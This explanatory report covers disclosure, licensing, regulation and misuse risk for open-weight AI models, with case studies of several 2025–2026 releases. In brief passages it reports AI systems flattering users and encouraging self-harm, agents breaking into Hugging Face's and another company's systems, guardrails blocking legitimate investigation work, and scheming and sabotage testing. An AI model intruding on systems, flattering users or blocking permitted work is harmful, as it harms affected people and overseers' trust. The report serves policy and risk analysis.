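# Distribution and deployment information in open-weight AI releases, and what it says about misuse risk

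## Open weights, release documents and misuse risk

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Other people can then copy the model, run it on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. Closed models stay on the servers of the companies that control them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a July estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber ability.

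Developers usually publish a model's weights with a licence and a model card, which describes the model's properties, tests, limits and intended use. They may also publish a technical report, a safety report, a deployment guide or an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and binds users only if a licence or contract makes it so. For most outsiders, these release documents are the first evidence about who will be able to misuse the model. Readers can hope to learn from them where the model is available, on what terms, and what machines it needs. It is harder to learn what a stranger could make of the model by retraining it, or who already has a copy.

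### What people can do with a set of weights

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and a program to run them has the working model, but may not be able to rebuild it. Open source in the traditional sense also covers the materials needed to study and reconstruct a system. According to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), there is no single accepted definition of an "open" model.

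Running a finished model is called inference. A closed model runs on the company's servers, while users can run an open-weight model on hardware they own or rent, including a laptop if the model is small enough.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour or abilities. It takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. In the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, expected that gap to widen. These lower requirements make it easier to adapt a model to a neglected language, but also to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

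Elicitation means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to draw out the most a model can do. People may get more ability out of a model over time even if its weights stay fixed. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, sees reason to retest a released model when someone connects it to web search or other software, fine-tunes it for a special field, or publishes a better agent framework (software that lets a model carry out a task in many steps). A release-day score therefore reflects the methods of that day as well as the model. The relevant measure for misuse is worst-case capability, the most dangerous performance a capable actor could get from the weights after modifying them.

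### From hosted access to free download

Developers can release a model with different degrees of openness. Under hosted access, people use the model on someone else's servers through a web page or a programming interface (API). Some hosts also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. A more open option is to give the weights to vetted researchers. A gated download lets anyone request the files but requires them to accept terms or obtain approval first, while a free download has no such condition.

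Staged release means moving along this range in steps, for example offering hosted access first and weights later, so that problems at one stage can come to light before the next. It is less clear how long a stage should last. NTIA quotes an estimate that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years, while rivals release new models every few weeks. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from February 2026, argues for "selective openness", with tiers of access between closed and fully open.

 

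An access gate controls only the first download, because an approved user can pass the files on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks the weights had leaked online. Distribution channels, the routes by which people get a model, multiply quickly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama models on Meta's own sites, on Hugging Face (a large public site for sharing models), on Kaggle and with partner companies. It also counts USB sticks and QR codes as possible routes. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network in which no single party can take a file down.

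Publishing weights also lets any company with servers host the model for its own customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that do. Many people use an open-weight model without ever downloading it, much as they would use a closed one, except that they can switch hosts if one objects to what they are doing.

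### What a host can do, and what ends with publication

A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it and act on what it finds. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

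Hosts can also correct mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

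| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host can look for misuse in the traffic | Nobody else sees what happens on a private machine |
| Filter | The host screens requests and answers | Whoever runs a copy can switch the filter off |
| Ban | The host closes the account | There is no account to close, though a gate can refuse new downloads |
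| Patch | The host changes the model for everyone | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdraw | The host turns the model off | The developer can take the files down but cannot recall copies |

The right-hand column overstates the loss a little. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads still slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Very large models also tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal requests. The left-hand column is optimistic about hosted models, because users get around their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts and their filters block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified Hugging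 Face's investigation as an attack, and its staff turned to open-weight models instead.

Few people in the policy dispute deny that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases much of his case against powerful open models on the fact that nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes him alongside Nvidia, which replied that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". More than 270 companies and organisations have signed the industry letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), conceding that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders find flaws in open models that would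 go unseen in closed ones. The disagreement is therefore over how much the loss of control matters, which depends on who exploits it to do harm.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Model-level safeguards, such as trained refusal of harmful requests, are part of the weights, so every copy comes with them. System-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, are separate from the weights and exist only where somebody runs them.

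Many developers publish a filter alongside their weights. The UK AI Security Institute says users can trivially disable such additions, but that they still help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and that other companies can build them into products. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote a joint paper for those companies in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), they warned that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" when others hold the weights, and advised firms to supply their own filters, access limits and human oversight. A bank will probably follow that advice, but someone who downloads a model to do harm has no reason to, so readers judging the risk of deliberate misuse should give little credit to system-level safeguards in an open release.

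Model-level safeguards deserve more credit, but how much has to be tested. Further training can weaken or remove them, sometimes unintentionally, and people then publish the altered copy of the released model. The UK AI Security Institute has more confidence in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since it is hard to make a model reveal what it never learned.

### Release and access

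Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which debates about openness tend to conflate. Release concerns whether a component of a system, such as its weights, code or documentation, is available, while access concerns whether people can actually use it. They divide access into resourcing (computing power and money), technical usability (skill, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the model is useful to a given person, in a language they speak).

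Closed models can be more accessible than open-weight models to people with no money or training. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, with the closed GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running either open model on one's own hardware required upwards of $200,000 in graphics processors, while the closed models needed only a browser. Solaiman and colleagues note that attackers have already used popular chat interfaces when planning terrorist attacks.

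Published weights can therefore be out of reach for people who lack hardware, skill or decent documentation, but none of these barriers is permanent. Developers make smaller models that imitate larger ones, and in the same comparison a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Free tools and courses help malicious users as well as students, and commercial hosts let people run models without their own hardware. Because publication cannot be undone, a developer who relies on a model's size to keep casual misusers away cannot withdraw the weights when that barrier weakens.

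### The 2024 NTIA report

The US government's main attempt to settle its policy on open weights began with an executive order by President Biden, which directed NTIA to weigh their risks and benefits. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, from its report of 30 July 2024, the agency considered three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the evidence while keeping the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

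NTIA (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. It also described how monitoring would work. The government would maintain indicators for particular risks and set thresholds for changing policy. If necessary, it would then restrict access to models or act elsewhere, for example on the materials needed for a biological attack.

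The agency saw a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might arrive only after they were published. Two years later, on 4 August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies that its new voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, though some officials had considered restricting such models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exclusion further limits what the government can learn about these models and leaves outsiders relying more on what developers choose to publish.

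### What a full account would contain

A complete description of how a developer distributes and deploys an open-weight model would cover nine items.

1. Channels: every route by which people get the model, including download sites, cloud hosts and the developer's own paid interface.
2. Dates: when each channel opened, so that a reader can see whether the developer staged the release and how long it watched hosted use before publishing the weights.
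3. Gates: what a person must do before downloading, and whom the developer turns away.
4. Licence: what users may do with the weights, including whether they may sell, modify and redistribute them.
5. Use policy: which uses the developer forbids, and whether the licence makes the list binding.
6. Hardware needs: the smallest machine that runs the model at a useful speed, including in compressed form.
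7. Hosts: which companies serve the model, and what filtering and monitoring each of them does.
8. Tests of modified versions: what the model could do after the developer's own staff, or outside testers, had retrained it or given it tools.
9. Monitoring after release: how the developer follows downloads, altered copies and reports of misuse, and what it will do if it learns of serious harm.

The eighth item bears most directly on threat actors, the people or groups who might misuse a model, because skilled ones will modify the weights. It is also among the rarest. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found tests of modified weights for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the documents mentioned staged deployment or any method for tracing a model after release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may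 have done the work without reporting it, but a reader who has only the documents cannot tell.

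## What developers disclose about distribution, and what the law requires

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger sample than these ten model families, but in less detail. They collected the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and recorded whether each card mentioned safety, whether the model came with a use policy, and which licence applied.

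Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card of some kind. Developers stated a licence for 425 (85.0%) and included safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), but only 106 models (21.2%) had a use policy.

### What the keyword search measured

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to find safety content. They took their categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 risk profile for generative AI, which covers twelve kinds of risk, including information security, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each category had a short list of words and word stems, and a card counted towards a category if it contained at least one of them.

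The amount of safety wording depended mostly on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards were dense with keywords, while those for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had few. Chae and colleagues fitted several kinds of curve to downloads and keyword counts, and in each one downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01). User demand evidently does not lead developers to write fuller cards, at least among models that are already popular. The sample stops at the 500th model, so it cannot show whether documentation gets worse among less popular ones.

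The category counts need more caution. Information security came up in 288 cards and CBRN in 256, but the CBRN list includes "danger" and any word beginning with "capabilit", and the security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praises a model's coding capabilities therefore counts towards both, so the CBRN count doesn't show that half of all developers had considered weapons. The 75.2% figure appears to come from the same search, since Chae and colleagues describe no separate test for a safety field.

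Keyword counts will also give a low score to a developer who puts safety results in a separate report and links to it from a short model card. Nor can they be used to distinguish a test result from a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues found many such warnings with no description of what the developer had tested or what kind of attack the safeguards had failed against.

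Chae and colleagues also counted models rather than companies, and 96 of the 500 are Qwen models, so one company's habits can shift the totals. On distribution, their survey covers little beyond licences and use policies, and they did not count channels, hosts or hardware needs.

They propose a standard safety card as a remedy. Developers would tick a box if testing had confirmed that retraining can defeat the safeguards, and would report how much effort it took. This would help anyone estimating misuse risk. The card also has a field for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, but developers should not fill in that field on a public page.

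### Why a use policy may bind nobody

A developer can forbid weapons work or fraud in a use policy and still have no legal claim against a user who ignores it, because a licence and a use policy take effect in different ways.

An open-source licence grants permission under copyright. Users don't have to agree to it, because without it they would have no right to copy the work. A US appeals court treated an open-source licence this way in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A use policy is a set of promises about conduct, which bind only the people who make them. According to Chae and colleagues, the developer therefore needs the user's consent, or something that courts accept in its place, such as terms that a buyer accepts by opening a package. US courts have generally refused to enforce terms behind a link the user had no reason to notice, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). If the model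 card does not mention the policy, the developer will struggle to show even that the user knew of it.

A permissive licence makes it harder for a developer to restrict use. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone use, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that bar use in particular fields. A policy against military use published alongside an Apache licence therefore withdraws some of the permission the licence grants. Apache 2.0 does not expressly prohibit such restrictions, but Chae and colleagues argue that its unconditional grant of rights leaves no room for them and will often override them.

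Permissive licences covered 307 of the 500 models, 223 of them under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 89 had custom licences that include use restrictions, and the cards for the 17 models in Google's Gemma family mention a separate use policy.

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, with rules on deception, illegal conduct and high-risk uses. However, the model cards do not refer to it, and most of the models carry an Apache 2.0 licence. Someone who downloads one of these models from Hugging Face gets unconditional permission to use it and no notice of the rules. The penalties Alibaba lists, such as warnings and removal, make sense for customers of its hosted service but are hard to apply to someone running a private copy. Chae and colleagues left Qwen's policy out of their count because the model cards do not mention it. Including it would have raised the share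 of models with a use policy from 21% to about 40%, without changing any downloader's legal position.

Custom licences have a slightly stronger legal basis. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify, although no court has settled the point. If they are right, a custom licence is only a contract, and binds only the people who accepted it. Gated downloads therefore have a legal use, because clicking "accept" supplies the consent that a contract needs. The licence would not bind someone who gets the files from an approved user without accepting it.

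Enforcement is also difficult in practice because developers cannot see what people do with their copies. Chae and colleagues argue that a policy can still shape what a community regards as acceptable, and that platforms such as Hugging Face could delist models with a record of misuse. That may restrain companies and hobbyists, but a person planning a cyberattack has already decided to break the criminal law. An estimate of deliberate misuse should therefore give almost no weight to a use policy on an open-weight model.

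### Distribution, use and impact in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their leading model. This third edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then showed the results to the companies, which could object or add information.

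Developers met, on average, 69% of the indicators on how they release a model. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes, nine named their top five distribution channels, and seven described the stages of release. Developers disclosed far less about what happened afterwards. They met 43% of the indicators on monitoring after release, 29% of those on impact, such as which products and governments use the model, and 25% of those on usage data. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its model.

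Five of the 13 had an open-weight model as their flagship. The table gives the percentage of indicators that each of them met.

| Indicators | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, including channels | 100 | 88 | 63 | 63 | 50 | 69 |
| Acceptable use policy | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 69 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 43 |
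| Impact | 86 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| Usage data | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Open-weight developers outscored closed ones on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100 across the whole index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call the most influential open developers, averaged 30. The companies whose models spread furthest therefore disclosed little about where those models went.

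Nobody can count uses of a model on private machines, but the scoring allows for that. A company generally earns the point if it says it lacks the information and names who has it. IBM earned points on usage while admitting that it knew little about how its customers use its models. DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own apps and paid interfaces, so they can see some of the traffic.

The index has weaknesses as evidence on open weights. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because Wan and colleagues had replaced or rewritten all but nine of the indicators, often making them stricter. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit one, so the researchers compiled those companies' entries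 from public material. A Chinese speaker on the team searched again for disclosures that English queries had missed, but the team may still have overlooked some.

The index's larger problem is its coverage. The researchers scored OpenAI on o3 and Mistral on Medium 3, both closed models, so the results do not cover either company's open-weight releases. Nvidia declined to take part, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI never answered. The index has no score for Moonshot, the Chinese start-up whose Kimi K3 model unsettled investors in July 2026.

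### The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

Neither model cards nor index scores are compulsory. The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires some of this documentation. Its Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2026. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the Act applies to any developer, anywhere in the world, who makes a model available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face.

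Article 53 gives developers, whom the Act calls providers, four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it.
- They must give companies that want to build the model into their own products the information needed to do so.
- They must have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content used for training.

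The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties but not the duties on copyright and training content. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage. Chae and colleagues note that a model card will often satisfy the information requirement. In effect, the developer can publish information of its own choosing instead of preparing a detailed file for the authorities.

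Whether a model gets the exemption depends largely on what counts as free and open-source. De Gregorio argued in May 2025 that under a strict reading, which would also require the training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption and developers might stop releasing them. Under a loose reading, very capable models could escape scrutiny. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settled part of the question by excluding licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, or that set extra terms for companies with very large numbers of users. Apache 2.0 and MIT qualify easily, so the permissive licences under which a use policy has no force are also the surest way to get the exemption.

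A model with systemic risk does not qualify for the exemption, whatever its licence. The Act presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps) to train the model, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. De Gregorio objects that rules of this kind assume the developer stays in control of the model. He was discussing a draft of the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the Act, which included commitments to secure unreleased weights and to monitor models on the market. Neither commitment affects copies that other people are already running. Evaluation before release avoids this problem, because the developer can still decide not to publish.

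### What the EU's Model Documentation Form covers

Developers who sign the Code of Practice can meet the documentation duties by filling in its Model Documentation Form. In the part on distribution and licences, the developer lists the channels through which people in the EU can get the model and the level of access at each, such as the weights themselves or only a paid interface. The developer also links to the licence, supplies a copy, or declares that there is none. Other parts of the form cover the release date, the acceptable use policy if one exists, the intended uses, and the hardware and software the model needs. A completed form would therefore cover channels, dates, licence, use policy and hardware, which are five of the nine items in a full account of distribution and deployment.

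Few people will read a completed documentation form. Each item in it is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies receive their part directly, while the authorities must request theirs and state why they need it. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the answers but does not require it. Outside researchers trying to judge misuse risk have no right to see the form.

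The developers of the most widely used open models may not fill it in. Wan and colleagues report that, of the five open-weight developers in the Transparency Index, IBM had signed the Code by the end of 2025 and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and AI21 Labs had not. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has to show some other way of doing so.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold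 and similar duties, but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Neither law exempts open weights. Under California's law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. It must then post a short report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to name the distribution channels or the companies that host the model, or report how the model behaves after retraining. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which would include any tests they had done on modified weights.

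| Rule | Whom it covers | What they disclose | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation for authorities and business users; public summary of training content | Exempt from the documentation duties under a free and open-source licence |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models presumed dangerous above 10^25 FLOPs, or designated | Documentation as above, plus reports of serious incidents | No exemption |
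| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework, report at release, incident reports within 15 days | Same as closed models |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Same as closed models |

### Whether the thresholds catch the main developers

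The compute thresholds in California and EU law exclude most open-weight models. Chae and colleagues conclude that California's SB 53 leaves out most of them because the few models known or expected to exceed its threshold of 10^26 operations are closed. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers some open-weight models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train Llama 3.1 405B, which puts that model above the EU threshold but below California's. Outside estimates for DeepSeek's V3 are about a third of the EU threshold, although V3 competed with the leading closed models of its day.

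DeepSeek's efficiency points to a general flaw in measuring risk by compute. De Gregorio argues that a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute and catch a harmless one trained inefficiently, and wants regulators to adjust the threshold based on capability tests. The problem is worse for open weights, because the strongest open models come from companies that have learned to train capable models with less compute.

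Outsiders also cannot easily check which developers exceed the compute threshold. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells closed models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues how much compute their final training runs used. Developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least.

Revenue is an even stranger proxy for misuse risk. The $500 million threshold covers Alibaba, Meta, Google and Nvidia. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, and DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether either company exceeds it. A start-up's model weights spread as fast as Meta's and are just as hard to recall, though there is a case for sparing small companies the paperwork.

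Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually uses a tiny fraction of that, so most people who publish an altered copy have no documentation duty under Article 53, even if the copy no longer behaves as the original developer's card describes.

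### The US federal review

The US federal government has no equivalent statute. Under a voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, companies give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Open-weight models are reportedly excluded, which would leave them without any federal check before release, so the sourcing for that claim needs careful checking.

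The most detailed account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It relies on several unnamed people who knew, perhaps only second-hand, of meetings at the White House on 4 August. They said the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The Straits Times, also citing unnamed people, reports that the exclusion extends to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports more cautiously that open-weight models "appear to have been left out" and that some companies working with them did not know whether they could submit them.

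Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarizes American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The people it cites say that an open-weight model that is not reviewed at first may still be reviewed later if its abilities increase sharply.

No official document confirms any of this. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Tech Brew noted that it had not commented on the exclusion. The four reports agree, but they may rely on the same few people describing the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. They are probably right about what officials told companies in August. The limits of the exclusion are much less certain, including whether a company could volunteer an open model for review and what ability would bring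 one back under review.

Tech Brew suggests two motives. Officials may want American companies to build more open models to compete with Chinese ones, and they may see little point in reviewing a model whose safeguards any downloader can remove. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the second argument because people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training a copy on their outputs. That is true, but it understates the difference, since the host of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

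A better reply is that officials could measure worst-case capability instead of testing the safeguards. The weeks before release are the last chance to act on the result by withholding the weights. As reported, however, the framework could apply to closed models but not open ones. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The closed version would be a candidate for review if officials judged it advanced enough, but the open version would not.

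MacCarthy goes further and would have the government ban open models that fail. He argues that bad actors would still need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to get the weights, and that US law can reach both. A ban could make a model harder to find and deter ordinary businesses from using it. But Mistral's BitTorrent release needed no such platform, and people who had downloaded a model before the ban would keep their copies. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and data centres abroad, and looks to an agreement with China to close that gap.

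## How five recent open-weight models were released

As long as governments don't restrict open-weight releases, developers decide who gets a model, when and on what terms. Five developers made different choices between August 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights without offering hosted access first. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, offered hosted access to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling and explained why it thought the release was safe. A group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus 1.5 as a gated download.

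The table compares the releases. A dash means that the developer's account of the release gives no answer.

| Model | Access before the weights | Weights published | Conditions on users | Conditions on large hosts | Public misuse testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | None | August 2025 | Apache 2.0; lawful use | None | OpenAI's tests, including retrained weights |
| Kimi K3 | Paid hosted access for 11 days | 27 July 2026 | Lawful use | Agreement with Moonshot above $20 million in yearly revenue | Joint UK and US government test, 23 July |
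| Inkling | – | By 31 July 2026 | – | – | Internal tests, four outside testers, retrained weights |
| GLM-5.3 | Selected partners from 14 August, wider hosted access later | 28 August 2026 | None on harmful use | Security review above $10 billion in yearly revenue | Z.ai's cyber scores |
| Apertus 1.5 | – | October 2026 | Apache 2.0; recorded agreement to a use policy | None | Manual tests in nine risk areas |

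### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face without first accepting terms. OpenAI does not sell access to the model through its own API, so other companies host it, and OpenAI could not monitor real users before it gave up control. The accompanying usage policy is a couple of sentences long and commits users to obeying the law. This avoids the conflict that a list of forbidden uses would create with the unconditional permission in Apache 2.0, but it does nothing to restrain people who are already willing to break the law.

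OpenAI relied on testing gpt-oss-120b before release. It retrained the model to see how dangerous others could make it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives one result. On questions about the practical, unwritten knowledge that biological work requires, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well.

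That result suggests that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, which is the usual argument for releasing a model. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so the models as a group can be a cause for concern even if one more release adds little risk.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its website, its desktop and coding products, and a paid API. On the launch page of its product site, Kimi, it promised to release the full weights by 27 July. It released them that day with a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express. For the eleven days in between, anyone willing to pay could use the model, but only through services whose hosts could see the traffic and close accounts.

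Moonshot said that during this interval it was working with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers to make the rollout reliable. It did not present the interval as a safety check, and it announced the release date for the weights on the first day, before outsiders had tested anything. The UK and US governments published their joint test on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later as planned. It might have stopped the release if the testers had found something alarming, but it had not made the date depend on any test result.

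The full licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page at Hugging Face doesn't prohibit any specific harmful uses. It does require users to "comply with applicable laws and regulations", which would let Moonshot treat a crime committed with the model as a breach of the licence, if it could identify the user.

The detailed conditions concern commercial use. "Model as a Service" companies let customers run or fine-tune a language model with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose. Companies must also display the name "Kimi K3" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

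These terms are stricter than Moonshot's earlier ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to the standard MIT text. The newsletter Interconnected calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

The licence has an odd effect on misuse, because it places its heaviest conditions on cloud hosts, which are best able to filter requests and ban users, and exempts internal use, defined as use that gives third parties no access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. Moonshot could use its agreements to require hosts to monitor for abuse. The licence also exempts anyone who gets the model through Moonshot's "certified inference partners", but the public text sets no safety standard for those partners. Small hosts below the revenue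 threshold may also have the fewest staff to look for abuse.

Kimi K3's display rule looks like the kind of extra term for very large companies that disqualifies a licence from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. This commercial clause has no safety purpose, but it could have the unintended effect of requiring Moonshot to document the model more fully than it would have to under a permissive licence.

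### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab gave the fullest public argument for a release. Its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) gives several reasons for releasing the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their own models. It adds that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions that developers build in, and that without strong open models, the knowledge of how to train and run AI may stay in a few companies.

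The company accepts that release is irreversible and that publishing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. It proposes to judge both the model and the "ecosystem", meaning everyone who would have to cope with misuse. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later, once organisations can patch their software faster or detect attacks earlier.

For Inkling, the company mostly asked whether the release would add risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests on weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, and retrained the model to look for worst-case abilities. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

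- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised a test.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered factors that a capability score can miss, such as whether the model's image and audio support or ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. These factors are more useful to consider than whether the model sets a new record, because a slightly weaker model that is much easier to run could reach more people.

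If developers compare each new model with the open models already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. Thinking Machines Lab's interest in the wider ecosystem could support such a review, but its conclusion about Inkling rests on the comparison with other models.

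The company lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as options for a staged release. It wants each stage to widen access only when the evidence supports it. It notes that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that giving more people access lets more people misuse them. The stages have to be short because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date. A developer following this approach would have to decide how much evidence is enough before competitors make the decision irrelevant.

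### GLM-5.3

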